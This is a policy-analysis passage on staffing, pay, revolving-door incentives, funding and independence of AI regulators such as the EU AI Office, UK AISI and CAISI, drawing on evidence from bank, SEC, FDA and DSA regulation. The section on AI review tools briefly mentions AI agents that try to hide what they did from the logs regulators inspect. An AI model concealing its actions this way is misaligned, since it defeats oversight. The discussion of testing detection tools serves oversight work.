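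Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, looked at smaller differences. The Federal Reserve supervises banks through twelve regional districts, and its records of examiners' hours show that the largest banks in each district get extra attention. A medium-sized bank can be among the largest in one district, while a bank of the same size ranks far lower in another. Hirtle and colleagues matched banks that were similar in size and other characteristics but differed in rank.

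The banks with more supervision had less risky loans and less volatile results, and industry downturns hurt them less. They did not grow more slowly or earn less, which suggests that supervision reduced risk at little cost to the banks. However, banks weren't randomly assigned to districts, so the matched banks may differ in ways that the records don't capture. The study also compares more supervision with somewhat less, so it doesn't show what happens when supervision nearly disappears.

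Together, these studies make it likely that experienced supervisors reduce risk-taking even when the rules don't change. There are two reasons to expect a weaker effect in AI. Bank examiners know from long experience what a bad loan looks like, while AI testers are still working out which results predict harm. Bank supervisors can also legally order a bank to change, so the studies provide little evidence about what extra testers would achieve at UK AISI or CAISI, which have no such powers.

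### Pay and recruitment

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, argues in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that talent is the main bottleneck for an institution like the AI Office. Pay is the most visible obstacle. *Regulating AI Agents* compares yearly base pay for technical staff, using senior roles for the public bodies. The comparison leaves out company shares, which can be worth more than the salary.

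| Employer | Yearly base pay for technical roles |
|---|---|
| AI Office | $52,000 to $109,000 |
| UK AISI | $126,000 to $175,000 |
| METR | $200,000 to $340,000 |
| Leading developers' European offices | $241,000 to $422,000, with some roles above $724,000 |

CAISI's staff are federal employees, so most of them probably cannot earn much more than $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in 2025. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told Congress that it is hard to recruit evaluators who could easily earn more in industry. He wants CAISI to attract talented people for "tours of duty", limited periods in government, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

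A House bill would give CAISI $20 million a year, and its sponsor thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million. If each employee costs $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing, $20 million pays for about 67 people and $100 million for about 333, which is enough for even the largest total in the caseload calculation.

The AI Office can't match the developers' pay, but matching UK AISI's would be cheap. The midpoints of the two technical pay ranges differ by about $70,000, or $2.8 million a year for 40 people, roughly the size of the safety unit. Even matching METR's midpoint would add only about $7.6 million a year to what the Office pays now. The Commission's rigid pay grades, which apply to everyone, are therefore a bigger obstacle than the money.

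UK AISI pays a premium only for the scarcest skills. Its policy staff earn $49,000 to $74,000, less than many of their counterparts in Brussels. The Centre for Future Generations' report *AI preparedness* recommends that European governments hire AI experts at close to industry pay. UK AISI's example suggests that a government can do this for a few dozen people without raising everyone's salary.

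Pay isn't the whole explanation for the difference in hiring. EU staff pay little tax, which narrows the gap with London. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* describes several other reasons why UK AISI had recruited about 250 people by August 2025, when the AI Office had about half as many:

- **Nationality:** Commission staff must be EU citizens, and there is political pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. UK AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for many technical roles.
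- **Speed:** The Commission takes several months to hire someone, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. The British government deliberately freed UK AISI from much of the civil service's usual procedure.
- **Place:** European AI experts tend to move to the United States or to cities such as London and Paris, rather than Brussels.
- **Money:** UK AISI started with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million.

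All four of these favour London, so it is difficult to say which matters most. The citizenship rule is probably the hardest to work around, because it shrinks the pool of candidates regardless of pay or hiring speed. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, told Transformer that the pool of AI talent with European nationality is very small. The AI Office has still hired some strong people, including researchers from Oxford and Google, and one from UK AISI. At least two of its staff moved to UK AISI in 2025.

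Senior posts were also slow to fill. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, according to tportal, so the head of the AI Office ran it as well. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse to lead the unit. He is an experienced EU official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct background in AI safety. Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the post was still empty in September 2025. Alessandro Abate now holds it.

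Slow hiring reduces a regulator's capacity every time somebody leaves. If staff stay for three years, each vacancy lasts six months, and each newcomer works at half speed for the first six months, the regulator loses 21 per cent of the work each post could provide. Cutting the vacancy to two months reduces the loss to 13 per cent. In a body with 82 posts, that is equivalent to about seven extra people.

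### Two accounts of the revolving door

Many of the people a regulator hires will later work for a developer, and some will have come from one. Critics of the revolving door think officials go easy on companies that might hire them. Others think officials who want a good job in industry work harder, because employers pay for a record of toughness and competence.

Both accounts fit the earlier calculation about an official who can hide a finding. In that example, a developer offered the official a favour worth 40, often the hint of a job. An official who values honesty at only 30 stays silent. If exposing a dangerous capability also builds a reputation worth 20 in later earnings, reporting is worth 50 and the official reports. The same job market can encourage either silence or reporting, depending on whether future employers reward leniency or skill.

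Evidence from lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, mostly supports the skill explanation. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. It measured toughness by the share of investors' losses that the SEC recovered, whether there were also criminal proceedings, and whether the SEC named the chief executive as a defendant. Lawyers who later joined private law firms had generally been tougher than those who didn't, although there were signs of leniency in parts of the sample.

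The result is evidence against the idea that lawyers who leave for the private sector usually have lenient records. It doesn't prove that the prospect of a job made them tougher, because law firms may hire the best lawyers, who would have won more anyway.

*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) used a large collection of online CVs and found that more US bank regulators leave for the private sector during booms. Their stays have also become shorter over time, especially among the better educated. More people both joined and left the regulatory agencies when enforcement was intense. If banks were rewarding leniency with jobs, we would expect departures to be highest when enforcement was weak.

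Lucca and colleagues think the pattern fits what they call regulatory schooling, in which officials become valuable to banks by learning complicated rules. Officials would still gain from making rules more complicated. The data show flows of people across whole states, so we can't tell from them whether a particular examiner did a particular bank a favour.

*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) examines individual decisions by US patent examiners, who judge on their own whether an application deserves a patent. Each examiner handles applications from many firms, and the patent office assigns applications almost at random within each technical field. Examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. They were also more lenient towards other firms that might plausibly have hired them, and the effect was strongest in years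 when firms were recruiting. The resulting patents received fewer citations, a common sign of lower quality.

This is stronger evidence of causation than either of the other studies provides. An examiner who leaves might have had a special regard for one firm, but that wouldn't explain leniency towards other potential employers, or why leniency increased when jobs were available.

The three results may conflict less than they appear to. An SEC lawyer works with colleagues on cases that end in a public settlement or trial, and opponents learn how good the lawyer is. A patent examiner works largely alone, and few people would notice one generous decision among thousands.

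An AI tester's position is probably closer to the examiner's. Much of the work is confidential, and the tester has examined most of the few likely employers. Since the US administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, skilled testers there have had less chance to build a public reputation. A regulator could make toughness good for a tester's career by publishing findings with the testers' names, where security allows, and by having at least two people judge every result.

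### Cooling-off periods, secondments and shares

A cooling-off period bars former officials from working for the companies they oversaw, usually for between six months and two years. It makes the promise of a future job less useful as a bribe, and it gives what an official knows about a developer's rivals time to become outdated. It also makes working for the regulator less attractive, because it limits where staff can go next.

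The midpoint of pay for technical staff at a developer's European office is about $330,000 a year, so an official who has to wait six months without income before taking such a job loses about $165,000. For someone who served two years at UK AISI, that is equivalent to a pay cut of about $82,000 a year, more than half the typical technical salary there. For someone who served four years, it is equivalent to a cut of about $41,000 a year.

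A narrow ban costs departing officials much less. One who can work for an organisation like METR during the ban, at around $270,000 a year, loses about $30,000 over six months. Alternatively, the regulator can keep paying the official's salary during the ban. In a body of 82 people who stay three years on average, about 27 leave each year. If half of them join developers, paying that half for six months at UK AISI's rates costs roughly $1 million a year. That is good value if it removes much of the incentive to please a future employer, though the regulator gets no work from the people it pays.

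Secondments, in which an employer lends somebody for a fixed time, can supply expertise that a regulator could never afford to hire. However, an engineer on loan from a developer already has a reason to favour it, because it still employs them and will decide on their next promotion. They shouldn't test their employer's models or see a rival's secrets, and with so few developers that leaves little for them to do, though they could still help to build test software. Loans from universities, government laboratories and other countries' AI institutes have fewer drawbacks.

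The tours of duty Kratsios favours fall somewhere in between. Someone who joins CAISI for two years will be thinking about the next job almost from the start, which makes a cooling-off period both more useful and more likely to deter applicants. Short tours also mean losing experience. The departure of the Texan thrift supervisors suggests that knowledge of particular companies matters, and an official who leaves after two years takes that knowledge away just as it becomes useful.

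Officials who own shares in a developer have a more direct conflict of interest. An official with $1 million of a company's shares loses $50,000 if an adverse finding cuts the company's value by 5 per cent. Banning officials from owning such shares removes this incentive and, unlike a cooling-off period, doesn't restrict their later careers.

Recruits from AI developers may own shares worth more than several years of government pay, and they may have no way to sell them if the company isn't listed on a stock exchange. Banning staff from owning such shares could exclude exactly the people a regulator needs. The regulator could instead require recruits to sell at the first opportunity and keep them away from that company's models until they do. This works for a team of 30 testers, but it works badly for a team of four biologists if three of them used to work for the same developer.

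### AI tools in place of staff

AI can already do some of the reading, as it did for METR's investigators and for Schwab and colleagues. In the caseload calculation, tools that halved the time needed for testing and reading documents would reduce the staff required by 14 directly and by 21 including overheads, from 82 to about 61.

Checking the tools uses up some of the staff time they save. A million-token transcript is about 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read. Reading just 100 of these in full, to see what the tools had missed, would occupy one official for about three years.

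It takes less work to plant cases whose answers the regulator knows. Staff could hide 50 invented incidents in a set of logs and count how many the tool finds. If it finds 45, it probably misses about one in ten, although with only 50 cases the true miss rate could easily be from 3 to 22 per cent. Real incidents may also be harder to spot than invented ones, especially when an agent has tried to hide what it did.

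AI tools help a regulator least with decisions that a person has to justify. A court will want to know why the regulator thought a risk was serious, and an official who can't explain the evidence without the tool will struggle to defend the decision. Developers can also use AI to write longer reports and release models more often, which would add to the regulator's work while its own tools reduce it.

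Many of the most capable tools come from the companies the regulator oversees. METR's investigators relied on OpenAI's model and computing to examine OpenAI's own agents. A public regulator that did the same would depend on a company in order to investigate it. A developer that runs the tool on its own servers may be able to see the regulator's queries and work out what it suspects. The Commission can have logging switched off when it tests a developer's model, but probably not when it rents one to read documents.

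The supplier or its government can also withdraw the tool, as the US government did when it put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos. A European regulator that had built its work around an American model could lose access to it because of a US government decision that had nothing to do with the regulator.

Using one developer's model to examine another's removes the most obvious conflict of interest. Using two models from different companies is better. If each misses 10 per cent of incidents and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1 per cent of incidents will be missed by both. Models trained on similar data probably make similar mistakes, so the real figure will lie between 1 and 10 per cent. The two suppliers may also share an interest in lenient regulation, but they would find it hard to act on that interest through their models without someone noticing.

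A regulator can avoid most of this dependence by running a model with publicly available weights on its own computers. Nobody else can then see the regulator's questions or withdraw the model. Such models are usually less capable than the best commercial ones, so they will miss more. Running one and checking its work also takes skilled engineers, whom the AI Office already struggles to recruit.

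## Who should pay for the regulator?

A government can pay for its regulator's staff and computers from taxes, through a yearly vote or a multi-year settlement. It can also make the industry pay, through a fee for each service or a general levy. These arrangements differ in who can cut the regulator's funding after an unwelcome decision, which depends at least as much on who sets the amount as on who pays it.

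### Yearly appropriations

Under appropriations, a legislature votes on the regulator's budget every year, which gives the committee that drafts the budget leverage over the regulator. The committee may use that leverage on a company's behalf. A company that dislikes an investigation can persuade a few committee members to trim the regulator's share without having to change the law or argue its case in public, and few other people will notice the cut.

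Congress created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) in 1992 to oversee Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two American companies that bought home loans from lenders. The companies covered OFHEO's costs, but it couldn't spend their money until Congress approved the amount in that year's appropriations bill. Federal bank regulators didn't need this approval. The requirement exposed OFHEO's budget to political pressure, and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up after the 2008 crash, found that the two companies reported spending more than $164 million on lobbying between 1999 and 2008.

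In 2004, OFHEO was examining Fannie Mae's accounts. According to OFHEO's 2006 report on the case, Fannie Mae's senior managers told lobbyists to use their contacts among congressional staff to get an inspector general to investigate the agency. They also told the lobbyists to get a clause into an appropriations bill that would cut OFHEO's funding until it had a new director. This is OFHEO's own account, and it had a stake in the dispute. Fannie Mae settled the case for $400 million without admitting or denying the findings.

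The lobbying did not keep OFHEO's budget down for long. Congress roughly doubled it between 2003 and 2006, but only after accounting scandals at both companies. Yearly appropriations can therefore help a regulator too.

In July 2008 Congress replaced OFHEO, the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, with an agency whose director sets the two companies' payments without asking Congress. Both companies were already close to collapse, and the new agency took control of them within six weeks, so the new funding arrangement was never properly tested. OFHEO had also lacked some of the legal powers that bank regulators have, such as broad discretion over how much capital a company must hold, so it is hard to say how much of its failure was due to its funding.

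### CAISI's budget

CAISI also depends on yearly appropriations. FedScoop reports that CAISI's $10 million for fiscal 2026 is the same as in each of the two previous years. A letter to Congress from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups gives the budget of CAISI's parent institute as $1.85 billion, so CAISI gets about 0.5 per cent of it.

The other $10 million, from the Technology Modernization Fund, is a loan. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026), since February 2024 the fund has required agencies to repay at least half of any new investment, and since May 2025 it has preferred full repayment. If the 50 per cent minimum applies, CAISI owes at least $5 million, or half of a year's appropriation. A second loan looks doubtful, since Congress gave the whole fund only $5 million in 2026.

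Proposals for CAISI's future budget range widely. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated the cost of the tasks the administration has given the centre, assuming about $350,000 a year for each technical employee.

| Source of the figure | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Appropriation for 2026 | $10 million |
| Appropriation plus this year's part of the loan | About $15 million |
| House bill H.R. 9363, for 2027 to 2032 | $20 million |
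| IFP's estimate for a minimal centre | $26 million |
| The president's request for 2027 | $27 million |
| IFP's estimate for a centre that does all its tasks | $84 million |
| Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor | $100 million |

The bill would authorise less than the president has requested. Obernolte called his own bill's figure "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* quotes him as saying nobody can yet know exactly how much CAISI needs. The chairman said in a statement published by the House Science Committee that the right figure might be even higher than those in the proposed amendments.

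Even if the bill passes, it will only authorise the $20 million. The appropriations committees will still decide every year whether CAISI gets it. The federal government is currently running on a stopgap law that expires on 11 December 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). Such laws usually hold spending near the previous year's level.

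Companies have been lobbying for CAISI to get more money. The Associated Press reports that OpenAI asked policymakers to increase its funding, and the signatories of the April letter include the software company Workday and a software trade association. This is the opposite of what Fannie Mae did. But CAISI has no power over developers, so the companies' support is poor evidence of how they would treat the budget of a body that could fine them.

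CAISI could also get money from outside the government. IFP recommends a bill that would create a charitable foundation, funded partly by companies, to support CAISI's parent institute. IFP wants the foundation to fund fellowships and partnerships, while appropriations still pay for the core work. A developer can stop funding a fellowship programme whenever it likes, so this money gives it more leverage than a compulsory levy would.

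### Multi-year settlements

A settlement fixes a regulator's budget for three to five years. This shifts leverage over the regulator to the finance ministry, mostly during the months when it negotiates the next settlement. If a four-year budget is open to lobbying only in its last year, the regulator can spend the first three years on difficult cases without worrying about next year's money, though it may still avoid starting one in the fourth.

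The £240 million that UK AISI received in 2025 seems to be roughly this kind of funding. But the promise is political, and a new government could revisit it.

A fixed budget can also become too small for the regulator's workload. If developers released twice as many models as expected, the regulator would have to test each one less thoroughly or leave some untested. A budget settlement could include a formula that adds money for each release above a certain number, but the finance ministry would then take on an open-ended cost.

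### Fees for each service

A regulator can charge companies a fee for each service they request, such as a product review. The regulator comes to rely on this income, and the companies can then ask for something in return.

Under a 1992 law, American drug companies pay the FDA a fee for each new drug application, now more than $4 million if the application includes clinical data. In exchange, the agency agreed to finish most standard reviews within 12 months, later reduced to 10. The law expires every five years, and the FDA negotiates the next set of targets with the industry before Congress renews it. Industry fees now pay for about two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs, so the agency can't easily let the law lapse.

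The fees paid for more reviewers, and approval times fell sharply, which helped patients waiting for treatments. But *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals bunched up in the weeks before the deadlines. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of receiving the FDA's most serious kind of warning, compared with drugs approved at other times.

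Few drugs are withdrawn, so the first estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff also disputed some of the data in a letter to the journal. Another possible explanation is that difficult applications take longer and so are more likely to be decided just before the deadline, whoever pays. But in 2012, Carpenter and three other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before the deadline. They also found signs that deadlines cut short the final stage of discussion. There is reasonably good evidence that deadlines can make decisions worse.

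The deadlines are a more likely cause of the harm than the fees. A legislature could charge fees without promising any deadline, but the industry would have less reason to support the fees.

Fees tied to review deadlines would be risky for AI regulation because model releases come in bursts. A regulator with enough testers for two models a month would have to halve its work on each if four arrived together and were all due in four weeks.

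If the regulator charged developers a flat fee for each model release, its income would rise and fall with the number of releases. A $5 million fee would bring in $100 million from 20 releases, but only $60 million if developers released 12 models the next year. The regulator would still have to investigate incidents involving older models. A flat fee is also harder on small companies, since $5 million is 0.025 per cent of annual revenue for a developer with $20 billion and 5 per cent for one with $100 million.

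### A levy on the industry

A general levy charges every company above some threshold, and companies can't reduce the bill by asking for fewer reviews. They can still go to court over how the regulator calculates it.

Under the Digital Services Act, the EU charges the largest online platforms and search engines a levy to cover the cost of supervising them. Each year the Commission estimates that cost for the following year and divides it according to how many people in the EU use each service and how many days of the year the service was subject to supervision. Under the Commission's fee rules, no company pays more than 0.05 per cent of its worldwide profit.

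The Commission sent out its first bills in November 2023, and Meta and TikTok sued. The Commission relied on two data companies, Sensor Tower and Similarweb, to count users, and described its method in an annex to each bill, according to the EU General Court's *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025).

The court annulled both companies' bills on 10 September 2025. The method of counting users was an essential part of the fee, so the Commission should have set it out in a delegated act, a general rule that the European Parliament and the member states can block. But the court found nothing wrong with the duty to pay. It kept the annulled bills in effect for up to 12 months after the judgments become final, so that the Commission can fix the mistake (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The General Court annuls the Commission's decisions setting the supervisory fee*, 2025).

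The Commission appealed both judgments, according to MLex's *Meta and TikTok supervisory fee wins appealed by EU Commission* (2026). Both appeals were still pending in March 2026, so the 12-month period had not begun.

Other companies sued too. Euronews (2025) counted five pending cases in March 2025, from Meta, TikTok and Google. A year later there were eleven, including cases from Amazon, Zalando and the pornography site Stripchat, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). Yet every company paid its 2025 bill on time, and the Commission collected all €54.8 million.

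The fees are tiny for companies of this size. Meta expected a bill of €11 million for 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025). That is less than a ten-thousandth of its revenue that year, which was about $164 billion. Meta and TikTok still challenged the fees in court, so a low fee does not prevent lawsuits.

Meta complained in part that the fee was unfair. *EU Court Tells Commission to Redraft Digital Services Act Fee Rules* (PYMNTS, 2025) reports that a company that makes a loss pays nothing, however many users it has. This is because the fee is capped at 0.05 per cent of profit.

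The fee disputes have not visibly slowed enforcement. In 2025 the Commission sent the platforms more than 80 requests for information and fined X €120 million. But X is not among the companies contesting their fees in court, so its fine is little evidence of how the Commission treats those companies.

The levy has raised more money than the Commission could use. The Commission charged €58.2 million in 2024 for work in 2025 but spent only €42.6 million, partly because new staff arrived later than planned. The surplus will count towards the cost estimate for 2027. The levy still funded the equivalent of about 138 full-time staff in 2025, nearly twice the 71 people in the AI Office's two enforcement units. The AI Act created no such levy on developers of general-purpose models, which may partly explain the difference.

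New York appears to have chosen a levy for its AI law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. The law creates an office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which already charges banks and insurers for their supervision. As amended in 2026, the law apparently lets the department divide the office's costs among the large frontier developers it covers. The levy leaves the office less exposed to yearly budget cuts than CAISI is, but only a handful of companies will pay it.

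### A levy of $100 million on AI developers

Obernolte's $100 million would be a small charge for the leading developers. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that its annualised revenue (usually a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve) passed $20 billion in 2025, and Anthropic reported $14 billion for itself in February 2026. The levy would have been about 0.3 per cent of the two companies' combined annualised revenue, and both have grown several times larger since then.

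Dividing the bill fairly is harder. If the levy were based on total revenue and Google's parent company, Alphabet, were the only other payer, Alphabet would owe about $92 million, because it took in more than $400 billion in 2025. Most of that revenue came from advertising, which has little to do with the risks of frontier models. If the levy were based on profit, as the EU's cap is, OpenAI would have paid nothing in 2025, because it lost billions of dollars. A levy based on the number of frontier models a company releases, or the computing power it uses to train them, would match the regulator's workload more closely. Developers would probably dispute those figures too, but a legislature can reduce the legal risk by writing the method into the law.

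A few companies would pay most of the fees under any formula. Suppose five developers owe $40 million, $30 million, $20 million, $6 million and $4 million, and each of the regulator's employees costs $300,000 a year, as in the earlier calculation.

| What happens | Income that year | Jobs the missing money would have paid for |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone pays | $100 million | 0 |
| The second-largest payer sues and withholds its share | $70 million | 100 |
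| The largest payer leaves the market | $60 million | 133 |
| Both happen | $30 million | 233 |

The regulator could ask the remaining companies to cover a funding gap. If the largest payer left, their bills would rise by two-thirds, and the second-largest payer would owe $50 million instead of $30 million. That would give that company a stronger reason to sue or leave as well.

A regulator's dependence on one company's money can affect its decisions even if the company never makes a threat. A director who is about to order the largest payer to withdraw a model will know that a third or more of the staff could lose their jobs if that company stops paying. The director may choose a milder order for that reason and sincerely believe it is the better one.

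The Office of Thrift Supervision, an American bank regulator, was funded by fees from the savings institutions it oversaw. A Senate investigation reported in 2011 that one bank, Washington Mutual, had supplied 12 to 15 per cent of the office's revenue. The office's director had called the bank's chief executive his "largest constituent" in an email. Examiners found serious problems at Washington Mutual year after year, but the office took little formal action before the bank failed in 2008. The fees were probably not the only reason, since the office generally preferred persuasion to formal orders. Lenders could also switch regulators by changing their type of licence, as the mortgage lender Countrywide did when it moved to the office in 2007.

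An AI developer would find it harder to leave, because it would owe a national levy for as long as it sold its models in the country. It would be unlikely to give up a market as large as the United States or the EU to save $40 million. A small country or a single state has more reason to worry that developers will leave.

Lawsuits are the more realistic danger, and the EU's experience suggests two protections. One is to require companies to pay the levy even while they challenge it in court, which is why eleven lawsuits have not interrupted the Commission's income. The other is a way to cover refunds if the regulator loses. The first Meta and TikTok cases took about a year and a half to reach judgment. In that time, the company that owes $30 million a year would have paid $45 million, and a court might order the regulator to return all of it with interest. A regulator could build a reserve,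 but a 5 per cent surcharge on the annual levy would take nine years to raise $45 million.

It would be simpler for the treasury to guarantee the regulator's budget and collect the levy itself. The regulator would then receive $100 million whether or not a developer paid, and its director would have no financial reason to be lenient with the largest developer. In return, the treasury would want a say over the total, which would bring back some of the political leverage that a levy is meant to remove. Setting the total in law for several years at a time would limit that leverage to renewal years.

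## How can a regulator be independent of politicians and still accountable?

A guaranteed budget stops politicians from pressuring a regulator by cutting its funding, but they can still dismiss its head, stop it from publishing, or give it a second aim that conflicts with safety. However, if elected politicians have no power over a regulator, its bad decisions are hard to correct.

Lawmakers usually separate control (telling a regulator beforehand what to decide) from accountability (making it explain its decisions afterwards to people who can question it and impose consequences). A regulator can answer to courts, auditors and a parliamentary committee for everything it does without taking instructions from any of them.

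### Five legal protections

A fixed term stops a new government from replacing a regulator's leaders straight away, and longer terms give more protection. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, has five seats with seven-year terms. If the terms are evenly staggered, a president fills about 2.9 seats in four years (4 × 5/7) and has usually chosen most of the commissioners by the next election. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has seven governors with 14-year terms, so a president fills only two seats in four years unless somebody leaves early.

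A rule allowing removal only for cause stops a government from ending an official's fixed term early because it dislikes a decision. The law lists the acceptable grounds, which for the FTC were "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026). A commissioner can challenge a dismissal in court. But the rule doesn't stop a government from pressing someone to resign. In January 2025 British ministers, who wanted the Competition and Markets Authority to do more for growth, pressed its chair to resign and chose a former head of Amazon's British business as interim chair.

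A separate budget keeps politicians from punishing a regulator through its funding, which Fannie Mae's managers tried to arrange in 2004.

Giving a regulator the right to publish its findings makes them harder to suppress. A duty to publish is stronger, because a government can persuade a director not to use a right. Both need exceptions for trade secrets and for details that would help an attacker, but whoever decides on the exceptions can use them to hide embarrassing findings.

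A single mandate means that officials don't have to weigh safety against another goal, such as exports, that their superiors may care about more.

These protections depend on one another. A director who has a right to publish but no protection from dismissal may be fired for using that right.

### Scoring independence on paper

In 2002 the political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi adapted an index of central bank independence to score regulators. His version has 21 indicators in five groups: the status of the agency's head, the status of its board, its relations with government and parliament, its control over its money and staff, and its powers. Each indicator gets a score between 0 and 1. A group's score is the average of its indicators, and the agency's score is the average of the five group scores.

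The table applies the six indicators for an agency's head to two imaginary American regulators and to CAISI under H.R. 9363, the House bill that would establish the centre in statute. At both imaginary regulators, the president appoints the head to a single seven-year term with the Senate's consent.

| Indicator | Head removable only for cause | Head removable at will | CAISI's director under H.R. 9363 |
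|---|---|---|---|
| Length of term | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Who appoints | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Rules on dismissal | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Ban on other government posts | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ban on reappointment | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Legal requirement of independence | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.06 |

The first head's score falls by only 0.11 points if the president can remove them at will, because every indicator in the group has the same weight. Yet the president could then end the seven-year term on its first day. The index also gives CAISI's director 0.33 for dismissal because the bill doesn't mention dismissal. In American law the power to appoint somebody normally includes the power to remove them, so the director's true protection is zero. Hanretty and Koop later replaced the equal weights with a statistical model that estimates how informative each indicator is about an agency's independence.

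Despite these flaws, the scores seem to reflect real differences between agencies, since formal independence helped predict how long agency heads kept their posts in Hanretty and Koop's study.

In *Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making* (2018), Koop and Hanretty compared competition authorities in OECD countries to test whether independence improves decisions. They measured quality using ratings from the trade journal Global Competition Review, which are based partly on the opinions of lawyers and economists. Authorities with more formal independence were rated higher. Formal duties to answer to politicians had no consistent effect on the ratings.

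The second result suggests that a legislature can demand explanations without making the regulator worse. But the people who rate competition authorities often represent the companies these authorities investigate. Countries that protect their agencies also tend to be well run, and statistical controls can only partly account for this. Competition authorities also apply methods that courts have refined over decades, while a frontier AI regulator would have to develop its own, so independence could help it less or more than it helps them.

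### CAISI in 2026

CAISI had almost none of the five protections when the White House began to intervene. In April, the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* attributes the removal to his ties to Anthropic, where he had been a researcher. The Pentagon had effectively blacklisted Anthropic in February, after the company refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance.

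A government may have good reasons not to let a developer's recent employee run the body that tests that developer's models. But a conflict-of-interest rule would apply to every developer and take effect before anyone was appointed. The centre's head of AI safety came from OpenAI and was still in his post in July.

The next director was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. At about the same time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials, science and technology director Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre. The invitation became public only in October, when The Information reported it, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

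On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. CAISI was not among the three bodies, and later that month the administration stopped it from publishing its own assessments.

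Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Kratsios and Cairncross on 30 June, asking them to let CAISI publish as much as possible (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). His argument was mostly about competition with China, since the centre's reports had exposed security flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

In July the White House started Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across the government, and left CAISI off the list of participants. Fall resigned on 20 July after three months. According to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*, the administration did not explain why, and Arvind Raman, who runs the centre's parent institute, took over temporarily. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

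On 29 September Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate policy, headed by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The force's leaders report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

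News emerged a week later of a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by 8 November staff were reporting informally to a White House office. The centre still had no permanent director.

The dismissal and the halt to publishing are well documented, but accounts of the reporting line depend on unnamed sources. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry, though nobody has produced an example of an altered finding.

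Legal protections would have prevented some of these events but not others. If the law had allowed removal only for cause, Burns could have challenged his dismissal, and a duty to publish would have made the June halt unlawful. Neither protection would have stopped the president from giving the classified tests to other agencies or leaving the centre out of Gold Eagle, because a government can sideline even an independent body by not consulting it.

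### Export controls and a delayed release

CAISI was already sidelined in June, when the government intervened directly in two companies' releases. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. It used export controls, which restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad. These rules can treat access by a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export, which may be why Anthropic took the models offline altogether. Lutnick lifted the restrictions after nearly three weeks, saying the company had addressed the government's concerns.

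The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks.

Transformer cites a Politico list of seven officials who gave their views when the White House first responded to Mythos. The list included Lutnick, Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, but nobody from CAISI. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. Bessent and Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access, while a deputy director of the National Economic Council argued for terms friendlier to the industry.

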